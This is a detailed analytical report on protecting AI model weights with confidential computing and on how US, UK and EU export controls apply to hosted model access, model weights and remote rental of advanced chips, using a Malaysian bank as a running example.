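- The developer has specified, audited and signed the code in advance, and the audit shows that the code doesn't leak the weights.

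The second condition effectively requires the third location for the key service. The first condition is a problem for the bank because NVIDIA excludes at least sophisticated physical attacks from what its protection covers. By that description, the protection wouldn't be enough for SL4 in an ordinary machine room. The bank could ask for a less capable model, though, since writing letters hardly requires dangerous capabilities.

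The hardware has improved since 2024. When a customer used eight of NVIDIA's older Hopper chips together in protected mode, the data passing between them was unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts those links for up to eight chips. This matters because large models don't fit on one chip. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight have nearly 1.5 terabytes. At one byte per weight, that is enough for a model with a trillion weights but not two trillion. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have up to a few trillion.

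NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs, which removes most of the size limit. VentureBeat describes the system, announced in January 2026, as the first to offer confidential computing across a whole rack.

Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic wrote their paper as a reference design for inference and don't claim that Claude runs this way. For the most dangerous models, they go further than RAND's three conditions and discuss keeping the weights unreadable from the start of training, even to the developer's own staff. Customers' demand for privacy may push developers towards such systems anyway. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a roughly 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch privacy-protecting clouds of this kind by mid-2027, and describes encrypted weights as an important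 step towards SL5.

### The cost in speed

If protection made the model run at half speed, the bank would need twice as many chips. Recent measurements suggest a much smaller slowdown, at least for a well-configured system.

NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion weights, on a server with its B300 chips and an Intel processor. It varied the load from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests and used short and long prompts. Turning on confidential computing reduced the text produced per second by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent. The average loss across the 14 settings in NVIDIA's table was just under 4 per cent, and only two settings reached the 98 per cent of normal performance that the company advertises.

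In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models with and without protection on one server with eight B200 chips. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they also have an interest in the results. Protection slowed MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, by about 1.5 per cent on four chips and about 3 per cent on eight, where the chips had to exchange more encrypted data. It slowed training by 10 to 13 per cent for the same reason.

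They also found much larger losses with standard software. On a single chip, a widely used program for serving models lost 35 to 39 per cent as shipped and less than 1 per cent after changes. Protection adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction the processor sends to the GPU, and a model needs many instructions for every piece of text. In a simplified test with 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.4 times as long under protection when the processor sent the instructions one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as a single bundle. The bank would therefore want the developer to configure the software.

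*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) supports this explanation. In its tests on B300 chips, the GPU's own multiplications ran at 99.8 per cent of normal speed under protection. The losses arose in the link between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. Loading a different model also sends a lot of data over that link, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which unprotected machines switched between models faster. Slower switching would matter little to the bank, which wants to run one model all day.

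None of these speed tests shows that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid say they assume it is secure and measure only the slowdown. A slowdown of a few per cent is unlikely to decide whether the developer agrees. The developer will care more about who can reach the machine and about its own ability to cut the bank off quickly.

The table assumes the developer controls the key policy wherever confidential computing is used. It includes an unprotected server on the customer's premises for comparison.

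| Arrangement | Location of the weights | Who could copy them in readable form | Who can switch the service off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-run region abroad, ordinary hardware | Cloud company's data centre in the foreign country | Cloud staff with access to the running machines, or anyone who controls both the file and its key | Developer or cloud company, at once |
| Provider-run region abroad, confidential computing | Same | Someone who compromises the key service or the approved software; cloud staff only through an attack the hardware doesn't cover | Cloud company at once; developer at once if it runs the service, otherwise at the next key check |
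| Local partner's data centre, confidential computing | Partner's building | Same weak points, with the partner's staff in physical control | Partner at once; developer at the next key check, or sooner if it manages the machines |
| Customer's premises, ordinary hardware | Customer's building | Any administrator of the machine | Customer; the developer has no dependable way |
| Customer's premises, confidential computing, connected | Customer's building | Someone who compromises the key service or the approved software, or who succeeds in a physical attack | Customer at once; developer at the next restart or renewal |
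| Customer's premises, confidential computing, air-gapped | Customer's building, with the key service or key also on site | Same, with more time to work unobserved | Customer at once; developer only when a time-limited key expires, if it issued one |

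## When access to a model counts as an export

The bank in Kuala Lumpur sends a letter to a server in Virginia and gets a draft back. Whether American law treats this exchange as an export depends largely on three advisory opinions about cloud computing, which BIS issued between 2009 and 2014, years before anyone sold access to a large language model. An advisory opinion is a letter in which the agency explains how the rules apply to facts one company has described. BIS has since dealt with AI models directly twice, in a 2025 rule on weights that it never enforced and in a June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline, but neither settled whether such an exchange is an export.

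### The three cloud opinions

The company that asked for the first opinion rented out computing capacity and couldn't see which programs its customers ran. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that selling computing capacity alone fell outside the EAR, but that giving a foreign customer a controlled program to install would be an export. Unpublished manuals or consulting help on using the service would also come under the EAR. This seldom affects a company that sells hosted access to a model, because its instructions are usually on a public website.

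BIS also had to decide who exports the results when a customer abroad downloads them. Under the EAR, an exporter is a person in the United States who has the authority to decide what leaves the country, and this authority belongs to a party that gets the main benefit of the transaction. BIS reasoned that the customer benefits from downloading its own results, so the provider isn't the exporter. But a customer abroad isn't in the United States, so it isn't the exporter either, and on these facts the transaction seems to have no exporter.

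American customers are in a worse position. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) gives the example of someone in India downloading controlled technical data that a US company put on a US cloud. The law firm expects that the government would hold the US company responsible.

The 2009 opinion also freed providers from having to ask about a customer's nationality, but they are still bound by section 744.6 of the EAR. It forbids US persons to knowingly assist certain weapons programmes without a licence, even if the assistance involves no exported item. BIS confirmed that this covers cloud services. A provider would need a licence if it knew that its service would directly help a customer design missiles in one of the listed countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider with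 strong grounds for suspicion couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody had told it.

The same letter dealt with an early ban on remote access. BIS let companies ship some powerful computers abroad without individual licences, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, physically or "computationally". The condition still applied if the buyer used the computer to provide a cloud service, but BIS made an exception for clouds that spread work over so many machines that nobody could tell which one a given user had reached.

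The second opinion, from January 2011, concerned a cloud provider some of whose network administrators were foreign nationals who might see controlled technology that customers had stored. BIS concluded that because the provider wasn't an exporter, it would not make a deemed export if they saw this material. Clif Burns, in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), objected that a person who shows controlled technology to a foreign national can make a deemed export without being an exporter, which is why the rules call it "deemed". He seems to be right, since the concept exists to cover disclosures in which nothing crosses a border. If the opinion is correct, the responsibility presumably falls on the customer. Nixon Peabody warns that the customer can't shift that responsibility to the provider by contract.

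The third opinion is the closest match for hosted AI models because the provider supplied the program as well as the machine. *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014) concerns an online shop whose customers used programs on the shop's server without downloading them. Foreign users sent in data and got processed data back, and BIS found that this involved no export of software. The company had asked specifically about encryption programs that it could not freely send to many foreign governments. BIS saw no basis for requiring a licence when those governments used the programs on a server in the United States.

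The opinion has one qualification, that "there may be export of technology in this context". BIS gave no example, but an answer that contains controlled information would be an obvious one. In the EAR, "technology" means roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so a draft reply about a card fee contains none. But if a hosted model gave a customer in Shenzhen unpublished instructions for building a controlled chipmaking tool, the answer could be an export even though the model itself had not been transferred.

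These advisory opinions offer limited protection, though lawyers still rely on them. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes them as specific to their facts, focused on providers, and never intended as a complete set of rules. Under BIS regulations, nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is "subject to the EAR". The agency can also change its position, as it did on large chip rentals in November 2026.

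### Release, encryption and keys

Sending an item abroad is an export even if nobody looks at it, but a release requires that a foreign person learn something. For a program, this means seeing its source code, which people can read. Giving a foreign person in the United States only object code, which machines run, is not a deemed export.

Since 2016 the EAR have also contained an exception for encrypted data. Sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export under this provision if it meets four conditions:

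- The material is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption keeps it unreadable all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party receives the means of decrypting it.
- The encryption complies with a US government standard called FIPS 140-2 or its successors, together with related official guidance, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the material in a country under a US arms embargo.

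The sender and the recipient can be the same company, so a business may use the exception for its own backups. Latham & Watkins give the example of a company that copies its unclassified emails to a server abroad. The company may not need to check whether the emails contain controlled technology, because no export takes place until it gives a foreign person the means to read them.

Anyone who shares "access information", such as a password or decryption key, knowing that this will lead to an unauthorised release needs the same permission as they would to share the technology itself. According to Latham & Watkins, even a file's location can count as access information.

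A December 2024 amendment added a rule on software licence keys, which let a customer use a program or renew permission to use it. BIS classifies a key the same way as the program it unlocks. Suppose a customer buys a program that needs no export licence, and the government later puts the customer on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified American items. The seller then needs an export licence to send the next renewal key as well. If the bank's machine has to renew its permission every 24 hours, a new export restriction might therefore take effect at the next renewal, even if the developer wanted to continue.

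### A user, an engineer and an encrypted copy

The 2014 opinion is fairly reassuring for the bank as a customer of hosted access, because neither the weights nor the program's source code leaves the server. It probably makes little difference if that server is in Singapore. BIS treated placing a program on a foreign server as an export, but not foreign customers' later use of it. The developer or cloud company has to deal with the rules once, when it sets up the Singapore copy, and not again for the bank's daily requests.

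Letting a foreign employee read the weights can also be an export. Suppose a developer in San Francisco hires a French engineer who isn't a permanent resident of the United States. If the weights are controlled technology, the deemed-export rule treats revealing them to her in the office as an export to France, and the developer needs a licence if it would need one to send the file there. The rule wouldn't apply if BIS regarded the weights as object code instead. If she took the file home to Paris, that would be an ordinary export in either case.

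It is also somewhat unclear when the engineer has received anything. She could scroll through billions of numbers without learning how the model works, and a login she never uses reveals nothing. But if she copies the file, she has everything of value in it. A cautious developer would apply for any necessary licence before giving her the login, because it may have trouble proving later what she did with her access.

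The 2011 opinion concerned a provider whose customers had stored their technology on its machines, so it could help a cloud company that hosts the developer's model, but it wouldn't help the developer with its own staff. Any responsibility for what the cloud company's foreign administrators see may fall on the developer, as the customer. The developer therefore has another reason, besides the risk of theft, to ask the cloud company exactly who can reach the file.

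The third case is the encrypted copy in the bank's own machine room. The encryption provision probably covers this copy while it is on the disk, provided that the developer keeps the key. A key service run by an outside cloud company might break that condition, because a third party would then have the means of decryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered such a service the most convenient choice, so the most convenient choice may conflict with export compliance.

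It is harder to say whether an export occurs when the machine decrypts the weights to answer a letter. The provision covers sending, taking and storing, but doesn't mention running. The developer could argue that there has been no release, because the key went only to a protected part of the hardware and no person in Malaysia can read the weights. But an ordinary export doesn't require anyone to read anything, and usable weights are now in Malaysia. A developer would be unwise to rely on the first argument without asking BIS. None of the three cloud opinions covers hardware that hides data from its own operator.

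Even if running the model in Malaysia is an export, the developer may not need a licence. That depends on how BIS classifies the weights, which the agency tried to settle for the largest models in January 2025.

### The 2025 rule on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a new export classification for weights, 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS evidently treats weights as technology, even though the same document describes AI models as software programs. BIS explained that a model's basic design is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, whereas the weights are the valuable product of training.

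The classification applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bank's 64 rented H100 chips would need more than 120 years to perform that many if each performed 400 trillion useful operations per second. BIS excluded published weights, which anyone can download. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the most powerful open one, because a foreign buyer could get something as good without permission. As open models improved, this second exclusion would have covered more and more closed models.

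Above the threshold, exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, including close allies. BIS argued that sending a model abroad always adds some risk of theft, even if the recipient is trustworthy and the country has good export controls. But it accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and it wrote an exception for this.

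*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, reproduces the text of the exception, which set conditions on both the recipient and the building where the weights were stored. The recipient and any ultimate parent had to be headquartered in the United States or one of a short list of partner countries. The recipient could then keep the weights in most of the world, but not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The building had to meet the security requirements in three paragraphs of BIS's guidelines for data centres. Companies had until January 2026 to meet these requirements, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule.

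Under this exception, an American cloud company could have kept a copy of a covered model in Johor to serve the bank, if its data centre was secure enough. The bank could not have received its own copy this way, because Malaysia wasn't on the list. To send it one, the developer would have had to apply for a licence, and BIS would have considered the country, the model's performance and the security measures the bank had accepted.

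The rule also applied to some models that no American company had trained. If a Malaysian company trained a large enough model in Johor on controlled American chips, BIS would have claimed authority over the resulting weights anywhere in the world. The company couldn't have avoided this by fine-tuning the model or by quantizing it, which means storing the weights with fewer digits. The rule extended an older principle in the EAR, under which the United States controls some foreign goods because they were made with American technology or equipment.

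BIS guidance gave companies that rented out chips a new warning, Red Flag 28. A red flag is a circumstance that should make a company ask more questions before it goes ahead. This one applied when a provider helped train a covered model for a customer headquartered outside the listed countries. BIS saw a "substantial risk" that such a customer would move the finished weights abroad without a licence, in which case the provider might have aided and abetted a violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

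Red Flag 28 partly departed from the 2009 opinion. A provider was still not automatically the exporter of what its customers made, but BIS now expected it to pay attention to what they made. If an Indonesian company had rented thousands of chips in Virginia and trained a covered model there, it would have held the weights in the United States, and downloading them to Jakarta would have been an ordinary export. The provider would have been well placed to ask about such a download beforehand.

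The rule changed little for hosted access. Its licence requirement applied to the movement of weights, and the bank receives no weights when it uses a model on the developer's server to draft a letter. Even the strictest American rule written for AI models therefore did not restrict their ordinary use by foreign customers.

BIS never enforced it. In May 2025, when most of the duties were to start, the agency announced that it would replace the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The text stayed in the EAR, however, and still included the provision on foreign-trained weights in April 2026. The rule of 19 November 2026 removed 4E091 and most of the rest of the 2025 rule, a year and a half after the announcement.

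### The order to Anthropic

The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. BIS sent it to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, citing national security. The Next Web (2026) reports that the restriction applied to "any foreign national" inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 had been available for only three days (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*).

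Anthropic shut down access for everybody the same day because it couldn't check users' nationality. That may not reflect poor preparation, since BIS had told providers of computing services in 2009 that they didn't have to ask. An internet address roughly indicates a customer's location, but not their nationality. Read literally, the reported wording also went beyond ordinary export law, which doesn't treat a permanent resident of the United States as a "foreign person".

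On 26 June the Commerce Department eased the block on Mythos 5 by granting exemptions, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

BIS's power to send such letters comes mainly from the part of the EAR that deals with dangerous users and uses. When the agency sees an unacceptable risk that, for example, an item will end up in a weapons programme, it can require a named company to get a licence without first publishing a rule. BIS could therefore act on a model that no enforced rule covered. But the licence requirement applies only to exports, and that part of the EAR doesn't explain why a foreigner's use of a hosted model counts as one.

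The objection follows from the 2014 opinion, since foreign customers never downloaded Fable 5. As Reddie observed, access to the model's capability is what crossed the border. The EAR control items, and a capability isn't obviously an item. The sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS regulate remote use, have argued that the agency lacks this power over remotely used chips.

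One way BIS could answer is to rely on its 2014 qualification and argue that a very capable model's answers may contain controlled technology. That could be true of some answers about, say, weapons design. But the letter covered all use, and it is hard to justify requiring a licence for a Danish dentist's appointment reminders because another customer might ask about missiles.

BIS might also cite its 2024 rule on software keys. An API key lets a customer use a program, and BIS classifies keys in the same way as the programs they unlock. The wording gives this argument some support, but the same reasoning would make every password for an online service an export of the software behind it. The 2014 opinion would then be wrong, and much of the cloud industry would have been exporting software for years without knowing it. The argument would also help BIS only where the program itself needed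 a licence.

The most promising route may be section 744.6, since it covers services and doesn't depend on an export. BIS said in 2009 that the section applies to cloud providers. The agency can also use it to inform particular US persons that they need a licence for specified activities. However, the section concerns support for listed kinds of weapons programmes and for certain military and intelligence users, so it would fit an order to stop serving a missile laboratory much better than an order to stop serving all foreigners.

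The letter had a firmer basis where it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of them presumably worked with the source code or the weights, and the deemed-export rule covers revealing source code or controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States. BIS applied the same order to these employees, its strongest case, and to ordinary customers, its weakest.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company and Anthropic customer, challenged the order in federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against its enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it described as integral to building and running its platform.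 It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind most of the EAR, and under a separate law on economic emergencies.

Legion had good reason to argue about the limits of the government's powers. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so showing that the order was hasty or badly explained wouldn't have been enough. The government could also have replied that it had never forbidden an American company to use Fable 5, and that Legion lost access because Anthropic chose to shut the model off for everyone. Legion would probably have responded that Anthropic had no other way to obey.

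Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore never chose between these arguments or ruled on whether hosted use can be an export. Diana Shutzer, one of the lawyers, still thought the case raised broader questions about the government's authority and the need for clear guidelines.

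The terms on which the models became available again are less clear. Spencer Fane refers to restored international access, and the Law360 headline describes the embargo as "lifted". That could mean that BIS withdrew its letter, or that it issued a licence with conditions. The difference matters to a bank that builds its correspondence around one of these models, because a licence can expire or exclude particular customers. The bank should ask the seller which happened and whether any conditions apply to Malaysian users.

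### Unpublished weights without 4E091

Unpublished weights are still subject to American export law, even though 4E091 has been removed. The EAR cover almost everything in the United States and almost everything of US origin wherever it is, apart from published material and a few other exclusions. An item that comes under the EAR but isn't on the control list is classed as EAR99, and usually needs no licence unless it is going to an embargoed country, a prohibited recipient or a prohibited use. The weights of a closed American model are probably now EAR99, though those of a specialised model might come under a control-list entry written for something else.

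If that is right, the developer could send the bank a copy of a closed model without a licence. It would refuse, but mainly for commercial and security reasons rather than because of export law. More strangely, under the same reading, a Chinese company that has no military connections and is not on the Entity List could perhaps also receive the weights lawfully. In November 2026 BIS restricted large rentals of advanced chips to Chinese companies, and in the same rule it deleted the only entry on its control list that named the weights produced with such chips. Developers guard their weights anyway, and if one tried to send a leading model to China, BIS could issue another is-informed letter, provided it found out in time.

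There is still no official answer to whether weights are technology, software or neither. BIS classified them as technology in 2025, but the entry that did so is gone, so the French engineer's position remains uncertain. The EAR do not cover information outside their definition of technology, and a developer could argue that weights are such information because a list of numbers doesn't tell anyone how to develop or produce an item. I doubt BIS would accept this, given its position in 2025.

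Weights trained abroad are now largely outside BIS's control. The provision that covered models trained on American chips depended on 4E091 and no longer covers anything. A Malaysian company that trains a model from scratch in Johor can probably send the weights wherever Malaysian law allows, though American rules on the chips still apply. If the company starts from a closed American model, it has to work out whether the result still counts as American. The EAR have percentage tests for foreign technology that contains controlled American technology, but they were not designed for a model in which further training has slightly changed every weight.

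### Britain and the European Union

British and EU law also focus on who can obtain the technology. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, an export includes sending software or technology out of the Union electronically or making it available online to people outside. Leaving a controlled file where someone in Malaysia can download it may therefore be enough. Under British government guidance on remote access and cloud services, the locations of the exporter and the intended recipient matter much more than the location of the servers. Both systems rely mainly on lists of controlled items, which have no general entry for AI model weights, though they can also require a licence for unlisted items with certain military or weapons uses. Hosted use is hard to class as an export of the model under either system, because the customer can't obtain the model, but an answer containing controlled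 technology could need a licence. If the bank bought its letter-drafting service from a developer in Paris or London, it would probably need no export licence there either.

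## Export rules on renting advanced chips remotely

If the bank in Kuala Lumpur were a subsidiary of a Chinese company, an American supplier would have needed an export licence to sell it 64 H100 chips. But until November 2026, the bank could apparently have rented 64 or even 6,000 of them in Johor without anyone needing a licence. BIS closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments on it. The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026 and regulates chips and the use of their computing power, but not model weights.

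### Renting what they couldn't buy

BIS has tightened its controls on advanced chips in steps since October 2022. It generally presumes that it will refuse licences to sell them to D:5 companies, but it relaxed this policy slightly in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) allows case-by-case review of applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau. Katten describes this as a limited opening for lower-performance chips.

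Export controls on advanced chips apply to shipments, and a customer who rents a chip remotely doesn't have it shipped to them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for the chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to rent them to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Smugglers probably took some of these chips on to China, but Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips while they could apparently rent them legally.

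### What needs a licence now

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer covered items if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to or for D:5 companies.

The covered items are advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. These are mainly entries 3A090 and 4A090 on the control list, excluding the paragraph of 3A090 on high-bandwidth memory. The rule still applies when the chips are built into a foreign-made server. The EAR normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of controlled American parts, but a company that knows about the prohibited use can't rely on that exemption.

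As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and only what the company knows at the time of the transaction counts. A supplier that honestly believes a data centre will serve only Malaysian banks doesn't break the rule if the operator finds Chinese customers two years later. But the supplier can't avoid asking, because BIS presumes it has knowledge if the data centre won't provide enough information about its customers.

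BIS decides licence applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply. WilmerHale point out that BIS can also use is-informed letters to require particular companies to get licences under this section.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. In the first five countries, the requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale to BIS. So if a Malaysian company owns the data centre in Johor, its supplier needs a licence to send more H100s, even if the bank is the only customer. An American cloud company in Johor could receive the same chips without a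 licence, but section 744.24 would still apply to it if it rented enough of them to D:5 companies.

### The threshold in chips

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs.

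Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758. A group of 757 H100s has 11,984,824 TPP, and one more takes it to 12,000,656, which is over the threshold. The National Law Review article gives the following figures for other hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
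| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

WilmerHale call the threshold "notably low". The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive chips totalling 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. 758 H100s fill 95 eight-chip servers, which together draw roughly a megawatt. In May 2025, BIS had directed exporters' attention to data centres above ten megawatts.

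However, 758 H100s aren't many for training a leading model. At 400 trillion useful operations per second each, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the 2025 rule began to cover weights. They are more than enough to fine-tune an open model or serve one to many users. So the rule starts well below the scale at which a Chinese company could train a rival to the best American models, and it also restricts a good deal of ordinary business use.

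The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so a cloud company can't avoid the threshold by splitting an order between them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If a cloud company rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta and moves work freely between them, the order counts as 800 chips.

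The customer might instead rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated cloud companies. None of the five exceeds the threshold alone, but the customer has 3,500 chips. Training one large model across five sites would be hard, and connecting them closely enough to do so might make them "linked". Answering users' questions is easier to divide, because each site can run its own copy of the model. The rule therefore restricts large clusters more than it restricts the total one customer can rent.

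Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also find it unclear whether a data centre must add together what it provides to separate D:5 customers. The answer determines whether an operator needs a licence to rent 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. A careful operator would add the two rentals together until BIS says otherwise.

### Firms that train or serve models for others

The rule also covers a Singaporean firm that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, BIS says in the preamble that the restriction includes customers from outside the D:5 countries that train models for a D:5 company, take part in the training, or only provide models to one. Whether a licence is required still depends on the amount of computing power and on what the exporter or data centre knows.

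Selling hosted access probably counts as providing a model. "Providing" most obviously means handing over the finished weights, but BIS wants to keep D:5 companies from using American computing power for "training or running" advanced models, and a hosted model runs on behalf of whoever sends it a question. A rule about chips can therefore cover hosted access to a foreign data centre, even though the user receives neither chips nor weights.

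It is harder to say how much computing power such a user has access to. Suppose the firm in Singapore serves a model on 2,000 H100s in Johor, and a Chinese retailer sends 3 per cent of the questions. It is more sensible to count only the computing the retailer uses, about 60 chips' worth and far below the threshold, than to count all 2,000 chips because any of them might answer its next question. If all of them counted, a single small Chinese customer could create a licence requirement for a large hosted service. An operator that doesn't want to rely on this argument can ask BIS or turn the retailer away.

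According to the National Law Review article, section 744.24 doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them and the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. On this reading, an operator in Virginia could rent 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence under this section, while the operator in Johor would need one to rent it 758. The company could probably also download the weights it had trained in Virginia, now that 4E091 has been removed. But American authorities can inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily, and the older ban on helping certain weapons programmes still applies to its operator.

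### When a data centre changes its customers

Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 and rented them to local companies. In March 2027 one of those companies leaves, and the operator wants to rent 800 of the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. Although the chips would stay in the same racks under the same owner, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence before the new customer starts. This applies even though the operator took no part in the original export from the United States.

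An upgrade could have the same effect. Replacing a D:5 customer's 300 H100s with 300 B300s would raise its total from about 4.7 million TPP to 16.2 million. The operator would have to notice this itself, because neither the customer nor the number of chips would have changed.

A supplier that ships covered chips without a licence must give the recipient a notice. According to Jones Day, the notice must state that providing more than 12 million TPP to D:5 companies requires a licence, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for this purpose has to obtain it. Katten add that the notice must be in writing and refer to BIS's guidance on knowing one's customers. The notice makes it difficult for the operator to claim later that it didn't know the rule, though it doesn't require the operator to promise the supplier anything.

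Some data centres were already renting this much computing power to D:5 companies before 19 November 2026. If they carry on as before, the provision on changes of use presumably doesn't apply. BIS instead gave them 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the operator must have obtained the licence by then, not just applied for it. An operator that applies promptly might still miss the deadline if BIS is slow.

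The provision refers to data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power but doesn't define the phrase. WilmerHale think BIS probably means the same 12,000,000 TPP. They also note that BIS hasn't identified which prohibition the licence would lift, so an operator may struggle to work out what it is applying for. The threatened penalty is vague too, but an operator that needs new Nvidia chips every few years can't easily ignore it.

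### Online shops and social media

The rule exempts computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. BIS considers these systems less dangerous to national security. A Chinese online retailer can therefore still rent 2,000 H100s in Johor to decide which shoes to show each visitor. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including who the customer is, how much computing power is involved and what checks the supplier made.

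The retailer loses the exemption if it also uses the chips to write product descriptions, because the definition excludes systems that generate new text, images or other content. This will be difficult to police because the same chips can do both jobs, and a company that only rents them out often can't see which programs its customers run. That company would have to rely on the retailer's word or install some way of checking.

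BIS has also contradicted itself about existing recommender-system services. The law firm Katten points out that one passage in the preamble gives their operators 90 days before they need a licence, although elsewhere the licence requirement doesn't apply to them at all. The firm advises anyone planning to rely on the exemption to confirm first that it is available.

### The older rule and the 50 per cent test

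BIS also claims that many of these rentals were already illegal. It cites section 744.23(a)(3), which dates from October 2023 and requires a licence to export advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. BIS now says that chips are "for" a company headquartered in a D:5 country if the company buys them, or if it is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, with more than 50 per cent of the centre's total computing power.

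An operator has to check both this test, which depends on the customer's share of the chips, and section 744.24, which depends on the amount rented. If a data centre has 100 H100s and a Chinese company rents 60, the older section applies on BIS's reading, although 60 chips are far below the new threshold in section 744.24. If a data centre has 10,000 and the Chinese company rents 2,000, only section 744.24 applies.

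BIS's reading fits the words of the older section reasonably well. A supplier that ships chips to a data centre built for one Chinese company is, in ordinary English, supplying them for that company. The reading doesn't necessarily conflict with BIS's 2009 cloud opinion either, because that opinion was about selling computing capacity and the older section is about shipping chips. A chip exporter may have needed a licence even if the cloud company that rented the chips out did not.

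But hardly anyone in the industry seems to have read the older section this way. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) states that American export controls did not previously bar data centres from providing remote access of this kind. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". If BIS tried to punish a company for a shipment in 2024, the company could argue with considerable force that the agency had never told anyone that renting counted.

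BIS says companies that broke the older rule should voluntarily disclose the violation. A supplier that discloses might get more lenient treatment, but it would also be accepting an interpretation that no court has approved. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing.

### Whether BIS has the authority

The BIS preamble calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS (2026) presents the rule in its press release as a way to stop companies from circumventing the restrictions on shipments. The legal argument is that the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and that BIS has long based such controls on what an item will be used for. It can require a licence for a machine tool that will make missile parts, even if the tool's owner sells only the parts. By the same logic, it can require a licence for chips that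 will do computing for a Chinese company.

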